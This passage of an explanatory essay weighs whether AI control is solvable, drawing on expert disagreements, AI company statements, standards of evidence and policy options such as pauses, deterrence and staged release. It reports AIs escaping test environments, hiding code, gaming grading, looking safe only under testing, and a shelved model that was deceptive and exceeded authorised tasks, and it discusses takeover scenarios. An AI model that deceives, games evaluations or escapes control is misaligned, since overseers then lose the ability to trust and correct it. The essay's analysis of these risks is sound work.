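| Present or past fact | Does the history of countermeasures apply to failures nobody can recover from? | 19.0% | 38.6% |
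| Values | How bad would the outcome be? | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining few per cent concerned definitions. People talked about facts more than anything else, but facts accounted for a much smaller share of their disagreements.

The first three examples come from a comparison of Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and discoveries to spread so fast that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He also expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy mainly answers that if there is no second chance, a countermeasure has to arrive before the failure. Two of their three root disagreements are about whether people could recover from a failure, so the claim that there is only one critical try is close to the centre of the dispute.

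The study has limits. One host chose all the guests, and some of the optimists who saw no near-term path to superintelligence were speaking about far weaker systems than today's. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. Still, the adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, which is mildly encouraging because evidence can change forecasts more easily than values.

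### Unsolved or unsolvable

Yampolskiy thinks lasting control is impossible. On the podcast, he compares a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a bug, then keep it bug-free for a century or more while it modified itself. The system could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where nobody had checked them.

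Comparing safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine assumes that safe superintelligence is impossible, which is the claim in dispute. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would violate well-tested laws of nature, and nobody has found a comparable law against a safe superintelligence. The containment proofs show that no single procedure works for every program, but they don't rule out a particular system that people can trust. Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof is better. In his earlier work, he argues that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable even in principle, and that computer scientists normally check this before they invest in a solution.

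Yudkowsky thinks a solution exists but that people won't find it in time with present methods. In practice this is almost as pessimistic as Yampolskiy's view, but it leaves a reason to do research and to gain time for it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, says literally everyone will most likely die, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

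More optimistic researchers expect to improve their methods on each generation of AI and to use trustworthy AIs to help secure the next. People who work on safety disagree about this plan too, and in memos for the February 2026 summit they debated whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or merely a hope.

Paul Christiano defended the value of learning from weaker systems in 2022, so his recent warnings deserve attention. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards AIs for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning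 to game the grading.

These warnings don't mean Christiano has abandoned his old argument, since he already worried in 2022 that nothing would force companies to use what they learned. If AI improves faster than he expected, companies will have less time to learn and more pressure to skip it.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has largely given up on containment. At a conference in August 2026, after AIs had escaped from test environments that summer, he said he didn't believe people could keep control by "just outthinking them so they can't escape", Egan reports. He would rather make AIs care more about people than about themselves, and thinks this might be possible "because we're still in control". On a panel with Hinton at the conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticised "doomerism" and "fear-mongering", though she also rejected utopian talk.

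In September, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. His figure is best understood as his warning that the risk is far too large to ignore.

### What AI companies say about their readiness

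The people building these systems don't claim to have solved the problem either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and were not clearly on track to solve the problem, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He considers the risk from today's models low.

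Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing ahead whatever the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down when safeguards can't keep pace. In 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, he thought slowing down made little sense. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially, if developers use the time to improve alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier".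 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Companies might exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Hinton suspects instead that investment gives them a reason to say AI won't go rogue. An admission that there is no plan is hard to explain as advertising, and it is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats alignment as an open scientific problem.

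### What would count as a solution

For most technologies, "solved" means that a method works well and that people can repair it when it doesn't. Spam filtering is solved in this sense, although some spam still gets through. If the one-try argument is right, people could not repair a control method after it failed on a system that nobody could stop. A method that works on today's models would then count as a solution only if there were good reason, beforehand, to trust it on the first such system.

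Success on weaker systems can be evidence that a training method is safe, but how much depends on whether the tests could have exposed a bad method. Suppose developers think it equally likely that a method gives AIs safe motives or only teaches them to look safe. AIs with safe motives pass every test, while AIs that only look safe pass each test 90% of the time, independently of the others. Five passes would then raise the chance that the motives are safe from 50% to only about 63%. If each test caught AIs that only look safe half the time, five passes would raise it to about 97%. If those AIs always passed, the chance would stay at 50% however many tests the developers ran.

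One objection to this standard is that no evidence could ever meet it. People could stop any system they can safely test, so a critic can dismiss every success as irrelevant to the system that matters, which would make "unsolved" true by definition. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint about forecasts of extinction. She told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they come to resemble religious arguments.

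Defenders of this standard can reply that it is a burden of proof on whoever wants to switch the system on, not a scientific prediction. An engineer likewise has to show that a bridge will stand, even if nobody has shown that it will fall. Indirect evidence can meet such a burden, as it did when physicists calculated that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

For AI, comparable evidence might come from researchers who plant hidden motives in models and see whether other teams can find them without being told what they are. Developers could also predict where a method will fail on the next, more capable model. If those predictions held up over several generations, including ones in which models tried to hide their motives, that would be a reason to think the developers understood the method and had not just been lucky. This evidence would fall short of certainty, but Yudkowsky's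 own standard doesn't require certainty, and Leike's reply that some imperfect things are good enough applies here too.

The objection still has some force against people who never say what evidence would satisfy them. If they reject each new kind of evidence after it arrives, they are in effect claiming that no evidence could ever be enough, without having argued for that claim. If their standard really can't be met, nobody could know that a superintelligence was safe, but that wouldn't show that it would be dangerous. Whether to build one anyway would depend on how much risk people are willing to accept. In a survey of 111 national security experts, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the most they would accept to keep pushing for American leadership in AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

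### The policies that follow

In October 2025 a public statement signed by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes it as a "proposal to require adequate safety measures" rather than an ordinary ban, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. But consensus would require an agreed standard of evidence, and experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred won't easily agree on one.

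Proposals for a slowdown differ mainly in length. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), while Amodei speaks of a year or two. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask only that the American government support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In the Cybernews survey, 39.2% of researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced AI, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

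For people who agree with Yampolskiy, the wait would never end, so the consistent policy is to build only narrow AI, such as systems that predict protein shapes. This would keep many of the benefits, but somebody would have to decide when a system had become too general and enforce that decision everywhere. Yudkowsky, who wants strict limits on computing power, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break them.

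Other proposals start from rivalry between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others. This doctrine assumes that the builders would stay in control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) concludes that states should deter one another from seeking such dominance by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it.

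Deterrence has the advantage that states needn't agree about the control problem. A country has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence whether it expects the rival to control the system or lose control of it. But it has to detect the project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. Deterrence could also delay superintelligence without bringing anyone closer to securing it.

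People who expect iteration to work tend to favour staged release, in which a company tests each model against its own safety rules and holds back those that fail. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

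This shows that a company will sometimes delay an important product because of a failed alignment test, which sceptics had good reason to doubt. But such a delay can be short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Holding back a release also mainly limits what a model can do to the public. Developers still have to run the model to test it, so for a system able to take over, the critical try could come inside the company, before anyone had decided whether to release it.

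A company's rules also bind only that company. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.
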